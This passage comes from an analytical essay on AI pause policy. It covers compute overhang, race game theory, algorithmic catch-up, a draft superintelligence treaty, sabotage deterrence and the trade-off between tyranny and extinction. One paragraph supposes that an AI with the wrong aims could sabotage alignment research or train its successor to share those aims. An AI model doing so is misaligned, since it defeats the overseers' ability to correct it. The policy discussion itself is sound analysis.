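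Carlsmith also worries that society won't have adapted to the progress that builds up during a pause. With steady development, people meet weak systems first and learn from their failures, but after a long pause they might meet much stronger ones all at once. Bostrom adds an extreme case in which a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models and nobody can control them any longer.

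The best reply is that a government can decide how companies use the extra computing power. Under Gan's learn-first policy, a company that resumes after a year may use only an eighth of its computing power for development, so it advances no faster than it would have without the pause. The other seven eighths can go to safety research. Slowing chip production would also shrink the overhang, but it would leave less computing power for safety.

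This reply works only if the restraint outlasts the pause. If a treaty collapses, its members can put all their resources into development the next day. For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed that rival countries be able to destroy each other's computing power. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which would probably last only about a year. Overhang is therefore a reason to plan how a pause will end, and it counts most heavily against long international bans that could end suddenly.

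### What people would do with the time

The effect of a pause can depend heavily on how companies use their computing power during it. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause in which companies use all of it to serve customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 63 percent. If they instead move the computing power they had used for development to safety research, the chance falls to about 20 percent. A simple ban on training stronger models could therefore waste most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project sees such a ban as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

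One plan is for human researchers to solve alignment themselves, so that nobody has to trust an AI system to do the work. Barnett and Scher think the missing knowledge could take decades to acquire. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, lowering a 20 percent risk to 1 percent takes about 28 years. Carlsmith, who describes human alignment researchers as "too scarce and slow", places more hope in automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much or all of the work.

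Automated research might need far less time. Bostrom's burst of progress halves the risk in about 1.3 years, and he expects the AI's own abilities to provide part of that progress. Amodei thinks slowing the growth of AI capabilities could give researchers an extra year or two. But a system with the wrong aims could sabotage the research, or train its successor to share its own aims instead of its makers'. The AI Futures Project likes the nine-month lag partly because it would delay when AI systems could do this. Carlsmith thinks making the automated researchers safe deserves serious effort even if alignment turns out to be hard.

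The evidence from 2026 shows that AI can help with safety research, but not that it can do the research without people. Anthropic already uses a model to score the transcripts from its safety audits. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra for the pacing model, write the simulations and edit the draft, then checked the results. In both cases people set the task. METR doubted that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and alignment research may be even harder to automate. Fewer of its tasks have checkable answers, because researchers can't yet test whether a method will work on a superintelligence. None of this evidence measures how much the work lowers the chance of catastrophe. The evidence makes a rate well above Binder's 10 percent a year plausible, but gives little support to a figure as precise as Gan's.

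Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to create much more intelligent people, whom Bostrom describes as genetically engineered supergeniuses, could also take decades. If the engineering had to happen before birth, they would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers.

At the current death rate, about 17 percent of the people alive today, or nearly 1.4 billion, would die during a 25-year wait. A state risk of 0.1 percent a year would add about a 2.5 percent chance of existential catastrophe. On the impersonal view, the wait could be reasonable if the only alternative were almost certain extinction. It makes much less sense for anyone who gives automated research a fair chance of success, since a pause of a few years would show whether that was working long before the new researchers were old enough to contribute.

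## When some developers stop and others do not

When Binder and Bostrom calculate how long to wait, they assume that everyone able to build superintelligence would wait. In practice, some developers might stop while others carry on. Grace records an early version of this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that campaigners for a slowdown have the most influence in the United States and on the companies that already care about safety, so their success could leave the outcome to foreign or reckless developers.

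The objection covers three harms. The new leader may be less careful, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Or it may keep control of its AI and use it to impose a worse political order, perhaps a permanent dictatorship. And even if the new leader is no worse than the old one, the old leader no longer has a lead that would let it be more cautious later, when the systems are more dangerous.

Someone who believes nobody could control a superintelligence should worry about the first and third harms but not the second, because a dictator couldn't control one either. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should worry almost entirely about the second.

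### A race between two countries

Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example with two countries. You think that if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and if humanity survives, the rival shapes the order. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

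To see what each country should do, we need values for the outcomes in which people survive. Let extinction be worth 0, an order led by your country 1, and an order led by the rival *b*. Suppose that the shared order is worth the midpoint, (1 + b)/2, and that each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush. The expected values for your country are then:

- Neither rushes: 0.9 × (1 + b)/2
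- Only you rush: 0.5
- Both rush: 0.25 + 0.2b
- Only the rival rushes: 0.4b

Mutual restraint is stable if neither side gains by being the only one to rush. Your country does not gain by rushing alone when *b* is above about 0.11. So a government should stick to mutual restraint unless it thinks a world led by its rival is worth less than about a ninth as much as a world led by itself.

A mutual race is also stable, because for any *b* up to 1, rushing is better than holding back when the rival rushes. The last column of the table shows how confident you must be that the rival will hold back for holding back to be your best choice.

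| Value of a rival-led order | Neither rushes | Only you rush | Both rush | Only the rival rushes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Never enough |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 16% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The other rows are stag hunts, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, so they only need confidence in each other to cooperate.

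Carlsmith thinks the common assumption that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may make the situation look harder than it is, and that the assumption can fulfil itself. If each government says that the other will obviously cheat, both lose the confidence that would have let them stop.

The example also separates the first two harms. Suppose a rival-led order is worth half as much as your own. If the rival rather than you builds superintelligence first, the expected value falls by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. The extra risk of extinction accounts for 0.1 of that loss, and the worse political order for the other 0.2. If the rival-led order is worth 0.9, the total loss is only 0.14, and most of it comes from the extra risk.

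Racing could also be more dangerous than the example assumes. Carlsmith notes that a second project can add risk because the two may fail in different ways. With *b* at 0.5, if a mutual race carries more than a 73 percent chance of extinction, joining it is no longer worthwhile, and holding back is best whatever the rival does.

All this assumes that both governments see a risk of losing control of AI. A government that sees none will rush whatever its rival does. If the shared order is worth the midpoint between winning and losing, that government doesn't prefer mutual restraint to an evenly matched race, so it has no reason to sign a treaty. The two governments are also likely to disagree about who is safer, and they can't both be right. Each may believe that the risk is 50 percent if it develops the AI itself and 60 percent if its rival does.

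### What moves governments from racing to restraint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model of the same choice. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of finishing first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and ruins both. A state that pauses and still wins is perfectly safe. The best choice depends on four variables:

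- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so a cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. More of it makes the winner harder to predict.

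These variables produce four kinds of situation. In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so bad that both pause without needing to trust each other. Grace's example of this kind of coordination is that almost nobody in the world eats sand, because hardly anyone would gain from it. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

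The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two equally capable states. The states race below the first threshold, are in Trust between the first and second thresholds, and both pause above the second.

| Conditions | Mutual pause is stable above a cost of | It is the only stable outcome above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
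| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21 |

Restraint is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is less clear who would win. A higher risk from racing makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but it also makes pausing alone a worse option, given the model's assumption that a state gains more speed by taking more risk.

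On the scale of Carlsmith's example, a cost of 1.6 in the first row means that a government values a world order led by its rival at 61 percent of one it leads itself, and a cost of 8.9 means 90 percent. The countries in his example needed to value a rival-led order at only 11 percent to keep a mutual pause stable, mainly because rushing alone added 40 percentage points of risk there and adds at most 15 here. A government's estimate of the danger therefore matters as much as its opinion of its rival.

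A state far ahead in capability can pause and lose almost nothing, since it will probably win anyway. A state far behind accepts near-certain defeat by pausing, so in the winner-takes-all case it will join a pause only if the cost of losing control is above about 4.2. If it races while the leader pauses, which is the situation opponents of partial restraint have in mind, its chances may still be poor. In one case of Subversion, racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent.

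The 15 percent figure has a weak basis because Roussel and colleagues took it from surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely various disasters are, not how much risk racing adds. The assumption that a pause removes all danger also favours restraint.

Roussel and colleagues list further gaps in the model. The states choose only once, cannot race at a more careful pace, and share the same view of the danger. The loser never builds its own superintelligence, which might be unsafe. They expect that a third or fourth competitor would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and that doubt about who is ahead would make it easier. Real governments also face elections, so a president may care more about the next four years than about the long-term national interest.

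The paper then argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. It cites open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But the thresholds depend on how strong that fear is relative to the value of winning, and a government may come to care more about both. Aguirre, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

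### Catching up with better algorithms

A rival that keeps working during a pause doesn't need as many chips as the leader, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A large data centre is also much easier for inspectors to find than a team with a new idea.

If the computing power needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a project with a fraction *f* of a paused leader's computing power catches up in

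h × log₂(1/f) months.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined many tests into one scale of ability, found a faster fall of about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

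| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Catching up with a tenth of the leader's | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of models the calculation uses. At fiftyfold, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in seven months.

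These times also assume that the rival gets no new hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms are together equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power each year. A rival that kept up that pace would close a tenfold gap in one year, which is why most plans for a pause include limits on chips.

Those limits would have to tighten as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a cap on computing power that keeps AI at today's level must fall to a sixth of its level each year, leaving less than half a percent of the original after three years. Carlsmith thinks a coalition could write this tightening into its rules, but he calls algorithmic progress one of his biggest uncertainties about international restraint.

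Progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on more capable AI, and they would have less computing power for experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a further reason in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time to see how much each had helped. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

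Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. If future advances work the same way, a project limited to few chips will gain much less from them than the table implies. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments used tiny models and the researchers extrapolated the result to large ones.

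AI systems that do AI research could also speed up development, even during a pause, by finding better algorithms faster than people have. Leaks from an international approval panel would help any panel member running a secret project catch up, so the pause would have to end sooner.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about controlling algorithms within one country. Governments already ban some kinds of biological and chemical research, and a serious law deters most people even when enforcement is imperfect. It is harder for a government to know what researchers in a hostile country are doing.

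### How much lead there is to burn

At the end of 2026, the best public model was about three months ahead of the best Chinese model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a combined index of AI ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

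The gap is wider on some other measures. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may better measure the real lead. Raschka points out that companies may have reached their scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

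No single American company has a lead as long as the country's. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability in October, and Google's best model tied with an earlier Anthropic model. A company that paused alone might lose first place within weeks, most likely to another American company. A law that bound all American companies could let them pause for the full length of the national lead, which is a strong reason to prefer regulation to appeals for individual companies to stop.

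The gap in computing power suggests a longer national lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later *Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power needs about 13 months to catch up with a paused leader. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of one year. The actual lead may be shorter, since a follower can concentrate its chips on one project and copy what has worked for others.

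The lead that could be used for a pause is therefore somewhere between three months and a little over a year. That could be long enough for the 3.6 months of testing in the first stage of Bostrom's pause. It might not be long enough for the year of safety research that begins Gan's learn-first policy, and it is far shorter than the decades that Barnett and Scher think alignment could take.

Nobody knows the exact size of the lead, so a developer that uses it to pause risks losing it. Suppose that in Carlsmith's two-country example, your country would certainly finish first if it kept going. A pause would lower the risk from your own system from 50 to 40 percent, but the rival might overtake you. If a rival-led order is worth half as much as your own, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 25 percent. Even if the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction,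 the pause is worthwhile at a chance of up to 17 percent.

So a government that strongly dislikes its rival can still have good reason to slow down. It also has to decide when to use the few months it has for a pause, because Gan argues for pausing early and Bostrom for pausing late.

### Whether China would keep going

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that the technology's economic and military value is enormous. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to convince or compel them to stop.

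He did leave room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny their rivals chips and chipmaking machines, which would hold those rivals back by a few years. They could then spend some of that time building AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. In effect, an alliance would lengthen its lead and then burn part of it. For example, if export controls cut a rival's computing power from a seventh of the leader's to a twentieth, the rival would need about 20 months to catch up with a paused leader instead of 13, at the sixfold rate.

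By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace and had proposed legislation to bring it about. This was a considerable change of emphasis for someone who had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but his January argument never ruled out pauses shorter than the lead over rivals. A rival that keeps going still has to catch up, so its determination to continue limits how long others can safely stop. That is a reason against a ten-year pause by the democracies alone, but it has little bearing on a three-month one.

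Amodei's critics question whether a Chinese lead would be so bad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that the danger to other countries depends on whether it is aggressive. The distinction is fair, and it should lead some people to rate a rival-led order more highly. But how a government behaves when other powers can resist it is weak evidence of what it would do once nobody could. The same is true of democracies, and Amodei himself warns that the AI tools they need against autocracies could create tyranny at home.

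Carlsmith thinks some advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this trade-off. Even a government that thinks a lasting tyranny would be less bad than extinction could find that the harm of a worse political order outweighs the extra risk, as in the two-country example.

Toby Ord is more hopeful about an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. He thinks sceptics assume the danger will stay as abstract and disputed as it is now. If AI advances gradually, leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do, and fear for their families and countries may persuade them where theoretical arguments failed. He also doubts that winning the race is a real alternative, because a country about to lose might attack first. He thinks most people who say compliance would be impossible to check have spent less than a day thinking about the problem.

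The disagreement is partly about timing. Amodei was describing how governments behaved at the start of 2026, while Ord is describing governments that have had a serious fright. Both situations are possible in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where two states can move from Preemption to Trust if they come to believe that losing control would be worse than they had thought. Ord recognises that his argument depends on gradual progress. If AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, the smaller disasters that would have alarmed leaders might never happen, and the country in front might gain several years' lead and lose its reason to negotiate.

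A government doesn't need to settle this before acting. It can offer to stop if its rival stops, and keep working until the rival agrees. If Amodei's prediction is right, the government gives up almost none of its lead by making the offer. If Ord is right, the offer helps build the confidence that a stag hunt requires, provided each side can tell whether the other has stopped.

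## The dangers of enforcing restraint

Rivals' promises to stop developing AI are unreliable unless someone can check whether they have stopped and act against those who cheat. But people who can inspect every data centre and halt any project have great power. They might use it to entrench themselves, their attempts to enforce the ban might start a war, or the ban might last long after the reason for it had gone. A pause that anyone can escape is less likely to cause these harms, so making restraint more effective can also make it more dangerous.

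### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press every other country to join. Scher and colleagues accepted that neither government was worried enough to sign it in 2025.

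The draft limits how much computation developers can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, would be illegal. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller projects would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't retrain them heavily.

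The treaty would give countries 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into registered sites that inspectors could visit. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to do the amount of training the treaty bans. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. The treaty would also monitor chip factories and ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

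An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern all this. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the treaty day to day.

### Who would hold the power

Within a country, the government can separate the power to approve AI from the power to use it, as it already does with aircraft. Carlsmith adds that governments routinely regulate new technologies, so this would not be a new kind of power.

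Rival states have no neutral body above them to do the same job. Whoever checks an American system has to learn its secrets, and may pass them to Beijing. Each way around this problem has a cost:

- The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would lose much of its lead.
- They could merge their work into one project, which would then control the most powerful AI in the world with no competitor to check it.
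- One coalition could approve its own systems and forbid everyone else's. It would keep its secrets and gain overwhelming power over other countries.
- They could approve nothing, which avoids the secrets problem but risks making the ban permanent.

The draft treaty mostly takes the last course. It would let nobody own a superintelligence, which would remove the largest source of concentrated power. But the US and Chinese governments would still learn a lot about everyone else, because developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors all their code and training data, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

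Defenders of strict controls on AI chips often compare them to controls on uranium, but critics argue that controlling chips could require much more surveillance. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control it without watching what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and to find the few dangerous ones, inspectors might have to look into the affairs of everybody who uses the chips. Critics know of no technical method that would avoid this. Whoever ran such a system would control a resource that much of the economy needs and could also see what people were doing with it. In a period when many democracies are weakening, a leader could use both powers to stay in office permanently.

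According to this argument, presenting restraint as a choice between a large risk of extinction and a short delay leaves out the risk of permanent tyranny, which the harshest controls might raise by more than they lower the danger from AI. The argument is against severe controls in particular, so someone can accept it and still support some export restrictions or a rule that chip sellers must know who their customers are.

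Scher and colleagues have a partial answer to the privacy problem. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore make illegal training impractical by insisting on slow connections, and they wouldn't need to read what users type. This works only while the finished models are safe to run. Once a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors have to know what people are using it for, which makes monitoring far more intrusive. A pause would therefore need less surveillance if it started before models reached that point.

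Better algorithms create a similar problem, because chip limits have to tighten to offset them. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed in the draft, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than one chip after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. This is one reason they also want to ban research on better algorithms.

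But to enforce a research ban, governments have to watch people. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. It estimates that the leading companies employed only about 5,000 technical staff in 2025. However, millions of people have some relevant training. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing secret research would require surveillance much scarier than chip monitoring. He guesses that chip controls alone can work for a few years. If so, a short pause can avoid the worst of this danger, though one lasting decades probably can't.

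The Council's voting rule helps prevent some abuses but permits others. Because decisions need both superpowers' votes, neither could turn the treaty against the other. But an urgent inspection of a suspicious site also needs both votes, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a ruling that it had cheated. Other countries would have no such protection, and the rule would not stop the two superpowers from running the system for their own benefit. The draft does limit urgent inspections to 20 a year in any country, and it promises asylum to people who report violations.

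### Enforcement and war

If sanctions failed, the treaty would allow force. A member with credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and sets limits on them. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and would have to publish its aims and stop once the danger was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

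These limits might make a strike on a small country less likely to spread, but they offer less protection if the target has nuclear weapons. A country that never signed has made no promise about retaliation, and a member under attack may break its promise. The Council would also review a strike only after a member had begun it. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective, because a government that knows what will provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by mistake.

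States might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe such a standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, no country would try to build a superintelligence alone, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The three writers say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist and trying to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

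Barnett and Scher think the world may end up by default with rival governments threatening to sabotage each other's AI development. They say the sabotage could start with hacking or secretly corrupting a model, and could escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. If the threats were believable enough, governments would hold back their own companies and nobody would need to attack. This arrangement is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other or negotiate.

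The arrangement requires each side to see what the other is building and be able to break it. Carlsmith finds it "dangerously unstable", partly because a country that learned to protect its data centres could ignore the threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects it to be temporary, because improvements in chips and algorithms keep changing what each side would have to destroy. It also warns that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who doesn't receive the message. AI research advances a little every day, so two governments could easily disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line. The line is fairly clear in nuclear deterrence, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack.

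The standoff could also last much longer than a race. Suppose a race takes three years and carries a 3 percent chance of war each year, while a standoff carries a 1 percent chance each year. After ten years, the standoff's total chance of war would be about 10 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the whole race. These figures are invented and leave out any war that follows the race, but they show why a threat that seems tolerable for a year may be a poor basis for a pause of decades.

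Leaving AI unrestrained could also start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether other countries might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, if they fear that American AI will become powerful enough to threaten their survival. They might do so even if the fear is mistaken. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected its abilities to the power of the American state, although a private company had built it.

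Patell and Guest would like the United States to reassure its rivals that it would never use AI to dominate them. They call this reassurance "restraint" and don't propose slowing AI down. But they find that convincing promises are hard to make. A government planning to dominate its rivals would make the same promises and wait. It would even give up more to be believed, since it has more to gain from avoiding an early attack. An honest government can't be sure what its successors will want, and the usual penalties for breaking a promise may not matter to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

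The task is easier when the rival is uncertain. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that AI could give anyone such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there, and a 50 percent chance that it would then destroy its rivals. Together these give the government a 12.5 percent chance of being destroyed. If it thinks a war would be a tenth as bad as its own destruction, and that an attack would certainly work, it should attack whenever that chance is above 10 percent. American reassurance that lowered the chance of the United States destroying its rivals to 30 percent would cut the overall risk to 7.5 percent, and the attack would no longer make sense. A pause that instead lowered the chance of the United States getting there to 10 percent would cut the overall risk to 2.5 percent.

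This is a considerable advantage of capability restraint, because rivals have less reason to worry about a country's intentions when it doesn't have the weapon. They would still need evidence that it had no secret project, which again requires inspections. A pause by agreement can therefore lower the risk of war from both racing and sabotage, but a pause that one side imposes by threats may only replace one cause of war with another. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ enormously on how likely such a war is.

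### How a temporary ban could become permanent

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium might turn into a permanent ban. People could plan to lift it and then balk when the time came, like someone who decides to go swimming and then stops at the edge of the cold water. People care much more about an unpleasant moment when it is immediate. Ordinary impatience would explain the swimmer's hesitation only if the future lost about half its value every minute.

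This could delay a launch forever. Suppose that the dangers of launching superintelligence count as a loss of 4, each year of delay counts as a loss of 1, and people give everything after the present year only 70 percent of its weight. Years before the planned date, they see no reason to postpone, because the launch is in the future either way and delay only adds to the loss. When the date arrives, launching means a loss of 4 now. Waiting a year reduces that to 2.8 in their minds and adds only 0.7 for the delay, for a total of 3.5. So they wait, and the following year they face the same choice.

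Bostrom adds that something similar could happen even if no individual reasons this way. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. His own timing model suggests this would cause a long delay more easily than an endless one, because successors with the same yearly chance of dying should stop waiting at the same level of AI risk. The delay becomes endless only if each new group also demands more safety than the last, or flinches like the swimmer.

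Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. A company that slows down while it is ahead has to decide again when a rival catches up. A national moratorium lasts longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it as a practical measure. Under a strict worldwide ban, no competitor can force a decision. But better algorithms can help developers get around a pause, which makes it hard to maintain and would also make it hard to keep forever. For this kind of reason, Carlsmith doubts that never building superintelligence is even an option.

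The draft treaty is designed to close those leaks, and it has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps for decades. In the accompanying text, they suggest lifting the ban when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and the world has strong controls on misuse. But the treaty's articles set no test for ending the ban. Members would review the treaty every three years, and it would continue unchanged unless both the United States and China agreed to amend it.

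A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. The remaining members could still attack it if it started to build superintelligence. These terms are sensible protection against a reckless government that wants to quit and race. But a country with good reason to think the ban had gone on too long also couldn't restart the competition by leaving.

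A sunset clause, under which the treaty expires unless its members renew it, would reverse the default. Suppose that at each review, each superpower independently has an 80 percent chance of wanting to continue. If ending the ban takes both votes, the ban has a 4 percent chance of ending at any one review and an 82 percent chance of surviving five reviews, or 15 years. If renewing it takes both votes, its chance of lasting that long is only 11 percent. The two governments would influence each other, but the choice of default would still matter a great deal. A sunset clause is good protection if alignment takes five years, but it would probably bring the race back too soon if alignment takes 30.

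### Power without restraint

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their treaty, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with hardly any public oversight, and they could gain more economic and military power than any government has ever had. A treaty that stops everyone from building such a system would also prevent anyone from using one to rule.

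Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained AI could concentrate power, and that a pause could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that isn't worried about losing control of AI might want a pause to keep a rival from achieving military supremacy. But he thinks it is far from obvious whether restraint would help on balance. If one country or coalition, even a democratic one, used its own AI to dominate everyone else and enforce the rules, the danger that Scher and colleagues want to remove would remain, but it would come from the enforcer.

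The value of extra time depends on what institutions do with it. A healthy democracy might use a ten-year pause to pass laws on who may command powerful AI, but a country whose courts and elections were already failing might be less able to govern AI at the end of the pause than at the start.

Careful design can reduce the risk of abuse. Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. The draft treaty does some of this. The United States and China would each check compliance separately, so neither would depend on a single inspectorate that the other might capture. The head of the technical body could tighten the rules in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The treaty itself has no such time limit. These safeguards all depend on somebody being strong enough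 to insist on them, which becomes less likely as the enforcers gain power.

### Whether tyranny is as bad as extinction

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even an extreme concentration of power, and that losing control of AI is the greater and less reversible danger. Others reply that a world of permanent oppression and suffering could be worse than no world. Carlsmith doesn't rank the two dangers, but he doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism to concentrate on extinction.

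Unlike extinction, tyranny usually ends. Dictators die, lose wars or find that their soldiers won't fire on a crowd. Advanced AI could remove some of these weaknesses by watching everyone and replacing the soldiers. A regime that enforced a ban on superintelligence, including on itself, would lack the most powerful tool for making its rule permanent, although it could still use existing AI for surveillance. A tyranny that grew out of restraint is therefore more likely to end than one whose rulers control a superintelligence. The exception is a regime that forbids advanced AI to everyone but itself, so whether the rules bind the enforcers may matter more than how strict the rules are.

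If a tyranny had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of ending within a century and more than a 99 percent chance within five centuries. On the impersonal view, such a tyranny would be a terrible episode in a future that might last millions of years, but it would be much worse on the person-affecting view, because many people alive today would spend the rest of their lives under it.

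The more likely a tyranny is to be permanent, the more often restraint must succeed to be worth attempting. In the earlier example, restraint would rescue 15 futures in 100 if it succeeded, and the attempt would spoil 5 whether or not it succeeded. Suppose all 5 spoiled futures are tyrannies. The table leaves out losses from delay and, in keeping with the impersonal view, counts only the permanent tyrannies.

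| Chance the tyranny is permanent | Badness compared with extinction | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 3% |
| 25% | Twice as bad | 17% |
| 100% | Equal | 33% |
| 50% | Three times as bad | 50% |
| 100% | Three times as bad | 100% |

Someone who considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction can still support restraint if they think any tyranny it leads to would probably end. If they expect the tyranny to last forever, they need much more confidence that the restraint will work.

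These figures leave out the tyrannies that restraint would prevent. Suppose that all the tyrannies are permanent and that restraint works half the time. It then saves 7.5 futures from extinction and causes 5 tyrannies, so it is worth attempting unless tyranny is more than one and a half times as bad as extinction. Now suppose that in 5 of the futures the example counted as fine, unrestrained AI would have let a few people rule forever. Restraint prevents half of those tyrannies, so the net increase is 2.5, and restraint is worth attempting unless tyranny is more than three times as bad as extinction. If better safeguards also halved the number of tyrannies that restraint caused, it would prevent as many as it caused, and fear of tyranny would be no reason to oppose it.

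## What past attempts at restraint have done

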